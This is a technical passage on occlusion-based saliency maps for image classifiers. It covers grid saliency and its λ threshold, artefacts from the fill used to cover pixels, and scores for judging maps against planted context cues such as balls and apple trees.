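Applying grid saliency to a classifier instead of a segmentation network takes only a small change to the method, but it loses some information. In a segmentation network, the request mask keeps the object visible and also selects the pixels whose scores have to recover. A classifier's score for "polar bear" isn't tied to a particular bear. If the photograph contains a second bear that the object mask leaves out, restoring that bear may be the easiest way to recover the score, and it will then appear in the map as context. The mask therefore has to cover every object of the class.

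The closest published experiments also keep the object visible, but they restore the context in a fixed order instead of searching for the part that matters. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) placed objects on a black background and gradually restored the real background on each side. The detectors did best with 50 to 100 extra pixels and worse with more. Faster R-CNN's performance on bottles fell 61% without any context. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) widened a visible band around each object from 0 to 50 pixels, in steps of 5, and then showed the full image. It tested ten models that retrieve images of similar objects rather than classify them, and all did much worse with the object alone than with the full image.

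*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that removing the natural context lowered recognition models' accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points, and that the choice among three neutral backgrounds made little difference. These models therefore usually lose some performance without context, which a context mask could help explain. None of these experiments shows whether gradient descent on a classifier would find the right part of the context.

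The classifier version of grid saliency may find cases that a background-only test misses. Xiao and colleagues distinguish images for which a classifier needs the background from images for which it needs both the object and the background. In the second case, the classifier is right on the full photograph but wrong when either part is missing, so showing it only the snow would not reveal that it needs the snow. Grid saliency can still find the snow because it tests the snow with the bear in view.

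### How λ decides what counts as a cue

Suppose a classifier gives "polar bear" a score of 0.95 on a full image. On a 4 by 4 grid, the bear fills four cells and the context fills twelve. The bear alone scores 0.40, and the bear with two cells of snow scores 0.93. The cost of restoring the two cells at $\lambda = 0.05$ is

$$2\times 0.05 + (0.95-0.93) = 0.12.$$

The empty mask has no area penalty but leaves a loss of $0.95-0.40 = 0.55$. The table gives the penalties at two values of $\lambda$.

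| Context restored | Score | Cost at λ = 0.05 | Cost at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Two cells of snow | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| All twelve context cells | 0.95 | 0.60 | 3.60 |

At $\lambda = 0.05$, the two-cell mask minimizes the objective, and the map shows the snow. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the empty mask minimizes it, and the map shows no context, even though the classifier and the image are the same. The change happens at $\lambda = 0.265$, where the two masks have equal objective values ($2\lambda + 0.02 = 0.55$).

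In general, a mask that restores $k$ whole cells and raises the score from $s_0$ to $s_M$, without exceeding the original score, beats the empty mask only if

$$\frac{s_M-s_0}{k} > \lambda.$$

So $\lambda$ acts as a detection threshold. The context appears in the map only if the restored cells add, on average, at least $\lambda$ each to the score.

This threshold can hide cues that are spread across many cells. If the same gain of 0.53 were divided evenly among all twelve context cells, each would add about 0.044. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the method would mark none of them, although the classifier loses more than half its score without the context. If any single cell of snow were enough to reach 0.93, the method could restore that one cell, for an objective value of 0.07. This is better than the sliding patch, which would show zero everywhere, but the map would mark only one cell of snow, apparently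 at random.

An empty mask can mean that the object is enough for the prediction, or that the penalty for restoring context outweighed the improvement in the loss. The final loss distinguishes the two. If it is close to zero, the prediction didn't depend on the context. If it is high, such as 0.55, the search failed to recover the prediction. In their work on street scenes, Hoyer and colleagues discarded every case with a final loss above 0.1. Anyone using the method on a classifier should probably report this loss next to each mask.

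They also varied $\lambda$ on the synthetic images, where they knew which texture went with which digit. A higher value gives a smaller region, which should localise the cue more tightly but is more likely to disappear altogether, leaving the cue undetected. Performance mostly declined smoothly as the settings moved away from the best ones, so the method doesn't depend on finding one exact value.

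Choosing $\lambda$ is harder when nobody knows which context the prediction needs. The published NeurIPS 2019 reviews of the paper include a complaint that it did not make clear how to set $\lambda$. Hoyer and colleagues say they chose their settings by looking at the two terms of the objective and inspecting the maps for a small set of images. They set $\lambda$ to 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for street scenes.

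These values are also difficult to reuse because Hoyer and colleagues don't state whether they calculate $\lVert M\rVert_1$ by summing over the mask's cells, summing over the pixels of the enlarged mask, or taking an average. The example above sums over the cells. If it averaged over the 16 cells, the switch would come at 4.24 instead of 0.265.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) avoid this problem in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. They argue that a mask's score and area have different units, so there is no clear way to compare masks made with different values of $\lambda$. They fix the area and look for the mask of that size with the highest score. They repeat this for areas from 5% to 80% of the image, and report the smallest area whose mask reaches a chosen score.

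They did this on classifiers without keeping the object visible, but the same approach would work for context. In the polar bear example, a user could look for the smallest amount of context that restores 90% of the original score, or 0.855. This would be the two cells of snow, if no single cell was enough. The user still has to choose a threshold, but 90% of the original score is much easier to justify than $\lambda = 0.05$.

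### Whether the search finds the least context

Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may not find the best mask. They found that the final mask usually contained more than the important pixels, and that they could often shrink it further without much harm to the prediction. The map is therefore more like an upper bound on the context a prediction needs than the minimum the method is meant to find.

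On a very coarse grid, we can check every combination of visible and hidden context cells by running each one through the classifier. Twelve context cells have only 4,096 combinations. The street scenes needed a mask of 16 by 32 cells, which has far too many combinations to check this way.

Another check is to repeat the search from different random starts. *What Pixels Are Enough?* did this for two ImageNet classifiers, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt. It measured the overlap between two masks as the area they shared divided by the total area they covered. For masks that preserved the class probability, the overlap averaged 0.62 between runs on the transformer and 0.60 between runs on ConvNeXt, but only 0.13 between the two classifiers. The masks therefore reflect the model, but a boundary that appears in one run may well move in the next. Grid saliency might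 be more stable because it uses a few large cells, though that would need testing.

Even a perfect search can have several correct answers. Shitole and colleagues found that many images had more than one set of patches sufficient for the classifier's prediction, and *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) finds these sets with beam search, which follows several candidate sets at once. A grid saliency map shows only one answer. If it marks the snow to the left of the bear, the snow to the right may have supported the prediction just as well, so its absence from the map is no evidence that the classifier ignores it.

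### Limits of keeping the object visible

The method needs an object mask. A segmentation network's own prediction provides one, but a classifier needs a mask from a person or another model. If the mask is too large, it includes some of the snow around the bear, and the method can't find a cue that was visible from the start. If it is too small, part of an ear falls outside it and may show up as context. Slight errors may not matter much. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* rotated its masks at random by about one degree, which shifted the results by 0.35 percentage points on average and didn't change the ranking of its ten retrieval models.

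Small objects are a problem for a coarse mask, because one cell may be larger than the object and restore a wide stretch of the scene at once. Hoyer and colleagues excluded objects of fewer than 10,000 pixels from their main analysis of street scenes for this reason. A finer mask would help but would bring back some of the risk of artefacts. Fong and Vedaldi also had trouble with very small objects, and they attributed this to the penalties they placed on the mask's area and roughness.

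Grid saliency also finds only context that supports the class. When Hoyer and colleagues trained segmentation networks on data that linked a texture to the digit nine, the networks became worse at recognising fours in unbiased test images, probably because the texture behind a four counted as evidence for a nine. The saliency maps did not show this effect, because restoring context that lowers the score for "four" can only increase the loss that the method minimises.

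When a prediction is wrong, one way around this is to compute the saliency map for the wrong class. In one photograph, a segmentation network labelled a cow on a road as a horse. Hoyer and colleagues computed the map for "horse", which showed the context responsible for the error. When they removed that context, the network labelled the cow correctly.

Like the sliding patch, grid saliency misses context that only repeats evidence the object provides. The bear alone recovers the full score, so the mask is empty. Finding such a cue requires covering the object, which grid saliency never does.

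The fill also affects the score of the object alone. A white bear on pale grey may lose its outline, and the method could then restore a dark patch of sea just because it makes the bear easier to see. To reduce this risk, Hoyer and colleagues tried five shades from black to white on each synthetic image and kept the one that gave the lowest loss with an empty mask.

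## What should replace the covered pixels?

The fill that replaces the covered pixels adds its own features to the image. A grey square, for example, has four straight edges and a flat interior, and very few training photographs contain one.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) describe a photograph for which a ResNet-50 classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowered this to 0.391, while greying out regions of the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. If the grey itself had no effect, these results would mean that the background matters far more than the car. But the probability fell less when a generative model filled the same regions with realistic content, so much of the original drop may have been a reaction to the grey. The drop may also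 have been smaller because the generated content restored some background that the classifier uses.

The two effects can be written separately. If $x_a$ is the image with the cue $q$ covered by fill $a$, and $x^{\setminus q}$ is the ideal image that simply lacks the cue, then

$$z_c(x)-z_c(x_a)=\underbrace{z_c(x)-z_c(x^{\setminus q})}_{\text{effect of the cue}}+\underbrace{z_c(x^{\setminus q})-z_c(x_a)}_{\text{reaction to the cover}}.$$

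The first part is Wang and Lu's $\Delta_q(x)$. An occlusion map shows only the sum of the parts, so a positive reaction to the cover can produce a false alarm, and a negative one can hide a real cue.

The classifier's reaction to the replacement pixels also distorts the context share. If covering any cell lowers the score by 0.1, regardless of what the cell contains, and the object fills 9 of 49 cells, the context share is 40/49, or 82%, even though the classifier may not use context.

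### Constant colour and noise

Filling the region with a constant colour or random noise removes everything inside it, including texture and colour, but leaves a visible boundary. Grey is popular because it is close to the average colour of ImageNet images and becomes zero after the usual preprocessing, but a network can still respond to zeros.

The cover's boundary matters most when it follows the outline of an object. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the bird in 1,000 photographs and measured how often Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, still gave the right class.

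| Fill over the bird | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3 |
| Blur | 26.4 |
| Grey | 13.3 |
| Inpainting | 8.9 |
| Noise | 4.4 |

They attribute the remaining accuracy to information about the bird that the fill failed to remove. The silhouette is still visible under grey, noise and blur. But some of the accuracy could come from the real background, which was never covered, so the fill with the lowest accuracy isn't necessarily the one that best removes the bird. Noise may have scored lowest partly because it disrupted the classifier's response to that background.

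A constant colour can also resemble a cue. A white patch on a grassy scene might look enough like snow to raise the score for "polar bear".

### Blur

Blur removes fine detail but leaves colour and large shapes, so blurred grass is still green. If the classifier uses the colour of the grass, blurring the grass barely changes the score, and the occlusion map doesn't show the cue. Blur is better suited to cues made of fine detail, such as small text.

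Fong and Vedaldi used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, which heavily smears a photograph. When Agarwal and Nguyen applied the same blur to 2,000 whole images, the average probability of the target class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among the thousand ImageNet classes.

### Inpainting

An inpainting model generates content that fits the visible surroundings. This avoids the hard edge, but it also changes what the occlusion map measures. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* defines the target as the classifier's average prediction over everything that could plausibly fill the gap:

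$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})=\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim p(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c\mid x_{\setminus r},x_r)\big].$$

Here $x_r$ is the content of the covered region and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the image. The method therefore removes only information that can't be predicted from the rest of the image. If snow surrounds the covered patch, the inpainting model will probably fill it with more snow, and the score will hardly change. The map is then dark over the snow even if the classifier relies on it heavily. Covering all the snow may not help, because an inpainting model trained on similar photographs may have learned to put snow around polar bears.

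Grid saliency covers the whole context and leaves only the object, which is especially hard for an inpainting model to fill in. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on 50 bird photographs with DeepFill-v1, the model pasted feathers and beaks into the background. They point out that it had not been trained on this task. A newer model would probably paint a more convincing background, but for a polar bear that background is likely to contain snow.

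Inpainting does well on some published tests, but a saliency map can score worse on these tests for highlighting context. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* compared fills for a ResNet classifier on 1,971 ImageNet images by the proportion of the saliency map that lay outside the object's bounding box. Its strongest inpainting model had the lowest proportion, which the paper treats as a sign of fewer artefacts. However, an inpainting model that restored a spurious cue would also lower the proportion. The result is therefore good evidence that inpainting helps to locate objects, but weak evidence that it helps to find context bias.

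The extra computation is manageable for one image. DeepFill-v1 takes about 0.2 seconds per fill on a graphics processor, so filling all 625 positions of a sliding patch with a stride of 8 would take about two minutes.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how badly fills can distort a classifier's predictions, an effect they call missingness bias. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation images into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, then removed more and more of the patches. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding image tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

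A vision transformer first converts each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so an occlusion method can delete the tokens for a covered region instead of replacing its pixels. The remaining tokens keep their original positions. A convolutional network doesn't allow this because it needs a complete grid of pixels.

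When half the patches were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image black, its changed predictions already mostly had little to do with the original class. Its predictions changed quickly even when the patches that a saliency map ranked as least important were removed first. ViT-S usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class.

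The main comparison changes both the classifier and the fill, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from dropping tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested ViT-S with blacked-out patches. The bias was already much smaller than in ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced it further, which means that much of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) likewise cites findings that vision transformers can keep up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the input blacked out.

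Replacing black with another colour did not solve the problem for ResNet-50. The average ImageNet colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and it also removed less information.

Jain and colleagues then tested LIME, which hides many regions at once. They generated explanations with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones. A user could therefore find a context cue with a black fill but miss it with a yellow one.

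This bias probably affects the sliding patch less. A 32-pixel patch hides only 2% of a 224-pixel image, while RISE hides about half and grid saliency can hide all of the context. Scattered black squares also look more like a crossword than a single solid block does. Jain and colleagues found the bias at every patch size they tried, from 14 to 56 pixels, but it was weaker for very large patches.

A classifier's reaction to the fill can easily be mistaken for reliance on context. In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to list all the objects in a photograph, then covered the people in 21,634 images with black rectangles and checked whether the other labels changed. ResNet-50's labels changed more than ViT-S's. This could mean that ResNet-50 relies more on people to recognise nearby objects, or that black rectangles disrupt it more. The comparison alone can't distinguish these explanations.

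Dropping tokens also has limits as a test for context. A token at the edge of a bear may contain both fur and snow. Jain and colleagues dropped every token that overlapped the covered area, so removing the snow this way would also remove the edge of the bear. Dropping tokens also can't implement the partly transparent masks that Fong and Vedaldi's method and grid saliency optimise, because each token is either present or absent.

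Another option is to retrain the network on images with patches removed. When Jain and colleagues removed half the patches during training, ResNet-50 became much less sensitive to blacked-out patches. But the retrained network is a different model and may have learned a different context bias. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) warn in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* that the pattern of covered pixels can also carry information about the class. For example, if the covers in the training images followed the objects' outlines, the network could learn to identify the class from the outlines.

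### The garden spider

A more recent result shows a cover producing what looks like a context cue. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, studied classifiers that divide their final features into a grid, average the cells, and compute the class scores from the average. This averaging step is called global average pooling. Because the last layer is linear, applying it to each cell first and averaging afterwards gives the same logits:

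$$z=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}Z_{u,v}.$$

$Z_{u,v}$ contains the class logits for one cell of an $H \times W$ grid, which show which class that part of the image supports. Karjauv covered the object's bounding box and counted the images in which at least one background cell still had the object's class as its top prediction. Across all ImageNet classes, this happened in 28.7% of images for ResNet-50 and 37.9% for MaxViT, which combines convolutions with a transformer's attention layers.

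The results varied widely between classes. The table gives the percentage of images with such a background cell before and after covering the object.

| Class | Classifier | Object visible (%) | Object covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | MaxViT | 100 | 98 |
| Bearskin (a tall military hat) | MaxViT | 100 | 98 |
| Jacamar (a tropical bird) | ResNet-50 | 33.3 | 71.8 |
| Garden spider | ResNet-50 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
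| European fire salamander | ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| Soup bowl | ResNet-50 | 0 | 20.0 |

Karjauv suggests that players, courts and uniforms are enough to produce the basketball and bearskin predictions. This is plausible, and covering the object should reveal this kind of context bias. The figures with the object visible are weaker evidence of it, because a background cell can also contain information from the nearby object.

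The last four classes are stranger, because covering the object made the background *more* likely to produce its class. One possible explanation is that foliage or tableware acts as a substitute for the object, and that its effect appears only when the object is gone. Karjauv tested this idea on one photograph of a garden spider, using ResNet-50:

1. In the original photograph, cells over the web predicted "spider web".
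2. With the spider covered, some of these cells switched to "garden spider".
3. After a generative model had removed the spider and filled in the web, the cells again predicted "spider web".
4. With the same cover placed on this spider-free image, some cells switched to "garden spider" again.

The natural web alone did not produce "garden spider" in step 3, so the switch to that label in step 4 depended on the cover. Changing the cover's colour made no difference. Perhaps a compact blob in the middle of a web looks enough like a spider, but Karjauv does not establish the cause.

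Karjauv demonstrated this artefact on only one sample, so we can't tell from it how much of the 33-point rise for garden spiders comes from the cover, or whether the same thing happens with jacamars and soup bowls. But the example shows that a user could mistake a reaction to the cover for reliance on the background, even after trying several colours.

### Choosing among five greys

Grid saliency offers a partial remedy. Hoyer and colleagues try five greys and keep the one with the lowest loss at an empty mask. That is the grey against which their segmentation network best recognises the object without context.

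Choosing the fill with the lowest loss takes only five runs of the network, and it would work for a classifier too. But it biases the result towards finding that the prediction needs no context, which could hide a real cue. Suppose a classifier uses snow to recognise wolves. A white fill may resemble snow closely enough to give the lowest loss, and the final map would then leave the snow out. All five fills are also flat colours with the same boundary, so comparing them can't show whether the classifier is reacting to the boundary itself.

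### A control with two fills

A reader can check a suspicious region by repeating the map with a very different fill and measuring how much each fill affects the output by itself. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) does something similar to the second step, using random pixel removal as a baseline for the effect of artefacts. It does so because it found that, for the VGG-16 classifier, removing the pixels that several saliency methods ranked highest changed the output about as much as removing random pixels.

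For context, the control could work as follows:

1. Compute the map with a grey fill and note the brightest context regions.
2. Cover the same regions with an unlike fill, such as inpainting. For a vision transformer, dropping tokens is another option. Two solid colours are too similar.
3. Paste the object onto a neutral background, such as plain concrete, and repeat both covers at the same size and position. The background must differ from the grey fill, or the grey cover will be invisible.
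4. Subtract the drops on the neutral background from the drops on the original image.
5. Trust a region only if a clear drop remains with both fills.

The following numbers are invented. Each is the drop in the margin (the "polar bear" logit minus the highest other logit) after covering one of three regions of the same photograph.

| Covered region | Grey: original / neutral | Inpainting: original / neutral | Remaining drop: grey / inpainting |
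|---|---|---|---|
| Caption in the corner | 1.8 / 0.4 | 1.5 / 0.1 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Dark water | 1.3 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Snow beside the bear | 1.6 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 0.0 |

The caption passes because a large drop remains with both fills. The water's apparent importance on the grey map was probably a false alarm, since a grey cover on concrete had almost the same effect. The subtraction is only an estimate, because a classifier may respond differently to grey on water than to grey on concrete. Repeating the control on several photographs would show how much the remaining drops vary by chance.

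The snow fails the control, but the classifier may still be using it. The inpainting model may have painted the snow back, which the user can check by looking at the filled image. If it did, the next step is to replace all the snow with bare ground and measure the drop again.

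## How is a saliency map scored when the bias is known?

To judge whether a saliency map is right, one has to know which cue the model uses. Nobody knows this for an ordinary photograph, so researchers plant a cue in the training data. The usual design has four steps:

1. Add a cue to the training images of one class, and record its position in each image.
2. Train one model on these images, and another on images in which the cue does not predict the class.
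3. Test both models on images without the link, to check that the first one learned to use the cue.
4. Compute saliency maps for both models and score them against the recorded positions.

The third step is needed because a model may not use the planted cue. A map that leaves the cue dark would then be correct but would score as a failure. Hoyer and colleagues checked their segmentation networks by testing them on unbiased digits and looking for a drop in the overlap between the predicted and true regions of the biased digit.

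One experiment in *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the network with a formula that outputs the fraction of a marked region's pixels that are visible, so there is no need to check what the model uses. But each pixel adds the same amount whatever else is visible, so the experiment doesn't cover redundancy between pixels. It also can't test Grad-CAM, which needs a network.

*Feature salience* (2026) warns that planted cues that stand out visually, such as artificial lesions in medical images, may inflate the scores of saliency methods. The unbiased model provides a control, because if its maps also highlight the cue, this is probably because the cue is conspicuous.

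### Detection and localisation scores

Hoyer and colleagues define one score for detection and another for localisation. Let $M(p)$ be the saliency of pixel $p$, $C$ the set of all context pixels, and $B$ the part of the context that contains the planted cue. In their images, $B$ is the upper or lower half of the background. The context bias detection score (CBD) is the average saliency of the context:

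$$\mathrm{CBD}=\frac{\sum_{p\in C}M(p)}{|C|}.$$

The context bias localisation score (CBL) is the share of that saliency that falls in the biased part:

$$\mathrm{CBL}=\frac{\sum_{p\in B}M(p)}{\sum_{p\in C}M(p)}.$$

Suppose a map has 12 context cells, 6 of them in the biased half. Two cells in that half are 0.9 and 0.6, one cell in the other half is 0.1, and the remaining nine are zero. The total is 1.6, so CBD is $1.6/12 = 0.13$ and CBL is $1.5/1.6 = 0.94$. A flat map with 0.5 in every cell has a CBD of 0.5 and a CBL of 0.5. Its detection score (CBD) is almost four times as high as the first map's, even though it contains no information about the cue.

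A CBD score therefore means little without the score for an unbiased model. If the flat map still scores 0.5 for an unbiased model, the method has detected nothing. If the other map's score falls from 0.13 to 0.02, the method has detected the bias despite the low score. Hoyer and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients had a high CBD for unbiased digits too.

CBD also depends on the scale of the map, since doubling every value doubles the score. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with classifiers in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*. They compared the saliency of an object under two models, one trained to name the object and one trained to name the scene. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the largest difference of five methods when they used average saliency, but the smallest when they used the object's share of each map. They attribute this to Grad-CAM's tendency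 to assign higher values and to its coarse maps, which spill over the object's edges.

CBL doesn't change with the scale of the map, but it ignores how much context saliency there is. A map whose only nonzero value is 0.001, in the biased half, scores a perfect 1. For an empty map, CBL is zero divided by zero, so anyone averaging it over many images has to say how they treated empty maps.

### Mass and rank accuracy

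Two more general scores come from Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They tested a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what material a small cyan sphere is made of. Every scene has the same plain background, so they could assume the evidence lay on the objects.

If $G$ is the region that should be salient and the map has no negative values, relevance mass accuracy is the share of all saliency that falls inside it:

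$$\mathrm{RMA}=\frac{\sum_{p\in G}M(p)}{\sum_{p}M(p)}.$$

Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If $G$ contains $K$ pixels, take the $K$ brightest pixels in the map, $T_K$, and count how many are in $G$:

$$\mathrm{RRA}=\frac{|T_K\cap G|}{K}.$$

Mass accuracy and rank accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a cue fills 2 of a map's 16 cells. If the cue's cells have a value of 0.2 each and the other 14 have 0.1 each, the cue holds the two highest-valued cells, so rank accuracy is 1, but mass accuracy is only $0.4/1.8 \approx 0.22$. If the cue's cells have 0.3 each, one other cell has 0.4 and the rest are zero, mass accuracy rises to 0.6, but rank accuracy falls to 0.5 because only one of the two highest-valued cells can come from the cue.

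A flat map's mass accuracy equals the fraction of the image that $G$ covers, and a random ordering has the same rank accuracy on average. If $G$ is a box around a cat and covers 60% of the image, the chance score is therefore 0.6. For a box around a small ball, it might be 0.02.

The meaning of a low score depends on what the mask marks. If it marks a planted cue that the model is known to use, a low score counts against the map. Li and colleagues point out that if the mask marks the object, a low score may mean that the map failed to find the evidence or that the model isn't using the object. Comparing a biased model with an unbiased one helps to distinguish these cases.

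### The perturbation curve

It is also possible to score a map without a mask, by covering the regions it ranks highest and watching the model's output. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) developed this approach. If $x^{(p)}$ is the image after the top $p$ regions have been replaced, the area over the perturbation curve is

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{P+1}\sum_{p=0}^{P}\big(f_c(x)-f_c(x^{(p)})\big).$$

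A high AOPC means that the score fell early and stayed low. With $P = 100$ steps, a drop of 0.8 gives an AOPC of 0.79 if it comes at the first step and 0.40 if it comes at step 51. Covering the regions in random order provides a baseline. The 2015 paper also reverses the order, covering the least relevant regions first, and measures the gap between the two curves.

The number of steps can affect which method looks best. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared three methods on two ImageNet classifiers and found that Integrated Gradients lowered the score fastest at first but then stalled. The AOPC alone would not show this change.

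### Balls and apple trees

Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, applied mass accuracy, rank accuracy and AOPC to image classifiers with two kinds of planted cue. For the compact cue, they added a ball at a random position to every cat picture, without covering the cat, and to no dog picture. This dataset had 8,545 images, 6,333 of them for training.

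The other cue was the whole background. The 3,224 images, 1,810 of them for training, showed apples, bananas, corn, peaches and pineapples pasted onto scenes such as apple trees, plates and desks. In the biased version, apples appeared only on apple trees and the other fruits on different backgrounds. In the unbiased version, every fruit appeared on varied backgrounds.

They trained a biased and an unbiased version of both EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV1 on each task. All eight models were pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives their accuracy on both kinds of test image.

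| Task | Classifier | Training data | Biased test images (%) | Unbiased test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | EfficientNet | Biased | 99 | 74 |
| Cat or dog | EfficientNet | Unbiased | 97 | 97 |
| Cat or dog | MobileNet | Biased | 97 | 80 |
| Cat or dog | MobileNet | Unbiased | 86 | 89 |
| Fruits | EfficientNet | Biased | 97 | 77 |
| Fruits | EfficientNet | Unbiased | 82 | 90 |
| Fruits | MobileNet | Biased | 98 | 77 |
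| Fruits | MobileNet | Unbiased | 95 | 96 |

The biased networks lost 17 to 25 points of accuracy when the link disappeared, so they had learned to use the cues. For fruits, the loss was 20 or 21 points. Apples make up only a fifth of the images, so the networks either missed nearly every apple or also mistook other fruits on apple trees for apples.

Schaaf and colleagues then computed maps for correctly classified images with four methods:

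- Grad-CAM.
- Integrated Gradients, with a black baseline.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time using fixed rules.
- Score-CAM, which covers the image according to each of the network's feature maps and weights that feature map by the resulting class score.

None of the methods is patch occlusion, although Score-CAM also covers parts of the image. Schaaf and colleagues enlarged the masks for the balls and fruits by 50% because these objects were small and some maps were blurry.

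All four methods revealed the ball. In the unbiased networks, 70 to 90% of the saliency fell on the cat and about 5 to 10% on the ball. In the biased networks, 20 to 50% fell on the cat and 30 to 80% on the ball. The ball's low share in the unbiased networks suggests that it wasn't attracting saliency just by being conspicuous. The shift was larger for EfficientNet, which had also lost more accuracy without the ball.

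The comparison between methods is less reliable. Grad-CAM often had the highest mass accuracy but consistently scored poorly on rank accuracy, so much of its saliency fell in the right area while its brightest pixels often did not. Integrated Gradients and LRP produce three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, which Schaaf and colleagues combined by adding their squares. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM produce only one value per pixel, so they skip this step. Squaring turns a ratio of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, so it changes the mass accuracy of some methods but not others.

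### Dogs without a ball

Schaaf and colleagues call their result for the dog pictures inconsistent. In the biased EfficientNet, most of the saliency for "dog" fell on the dog, but covering the highest-ranked regions had almost no effect, with an AOPC of 0.00 or 0.01 for all four methods. For cats, the AOPC was 0.72 with Integrated Gradients and 0.67 with LRP.

They suggest that the network based its decision almost entirely on the ball. If there was no ball, it could classify the image as "dog" without using any feature of the dog. Saliency still had to appear somewhere in the maps, and the animal was a likely place. Someone looking only at these maps would probably wrongly conclude that the network recognised dogs by their appearance.

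A saliency map can't mark a cue that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) showed this with a classifier for sheep and cows that had learned to rely on a red patch. The classifier often mistook sheep without the patch for cows, and Grad-CAM could not show why. Tracing the error back to influential training images revealed the patch.

### When the cue fills the background

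The mask for each fruit class marked the fruit, so reliance on the tree should lower the scores, and it did. In EfficientNet, the apple's mass accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower in the biased network than in the unbiased one, and its rank accuracy about 30 points lower. The apple's scores also fell in MobileNet, and no other fruit showed such a clear shift.

Yet covering the regions that the maps ranked highest hardly changed the predictions. The table gives the AOPC for apples.

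| Classifier | Training data | Grad-CAM | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Score-CAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | Biased | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| MobileNet | Biased | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| EfficientNet | Unbiased | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| MobileNet | Unbiased | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

In the biased networks, every method had a worse AOPC score than covering regions at random. Someone using AOPC alone would judge these maps useless, even though the bias showed up in their mass and rank scores.

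The most likely explanation is that the network could still recognise the tree from the parts left visible. Schaaf and colleagues covered 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, which is at most 16% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, the usual size for these networks. If the regions fell on the tree, most of it stayed visible. In the unbiased networks, the same number of regions could hide much of a small apple, and the score fell sharply.

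It is harder to explain why a random order did better. The score for the random order isn't broken down by class, so it may include the other four fruits, which the networks did recognise by their appearance. Scattered covers may also disturb a classifier more than adjoining ones. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that random removal leaves isolated pixels, and that this isolation contributes to the drop in the score.

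Schaaf and colleagues take the low AOPC as a sign that the networks relied on something large, and conclude that all four methods detected the background bias. The conclusion about detection seems fair, because the mass scores changed so much between the biased and unbiased networks. But the scores did not test whether the maps localised the part of the tree that mattered, because the whole background counted as the cue.

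A low AOPC alone doesn't reveal a bias, since a poor map would also produce a low AOPC. A simple way to distinguish the two causes is to keep covering the context until none is left. If the class score stays high for 100 regions and then drops sharply, the cue was large or redundant. If the score is still high when the whole background is covered, the model didn't need the background.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts are not unusual. A score for whether the selected features are sufficient and one for whether they are necessary can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They argue that the purpose of the explanation must justify the choice of score. Someone looking for a spurious cue needs to know where the evidence is, even if no single small part of it is necessary,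 so the mass and rank scores are better for judging whether a map locates the apple trees.

### Blank context and the floor

Real photographs have no planted cue, but a mask of the object is enough to compute a map's context share, which is 1 minus the mass accuracy for the object. Adhikari and colleagues computed this share for Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and three other methods, but not for patch occlusion.

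With Score-CAM, the context share was below 40% for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and above 60% for the one trained on only nine classes. The nine-class network also had the larger background gap. The context share was higher in images that the ImageNet-trained network got wrong, by about 20% on ImageNet-9.

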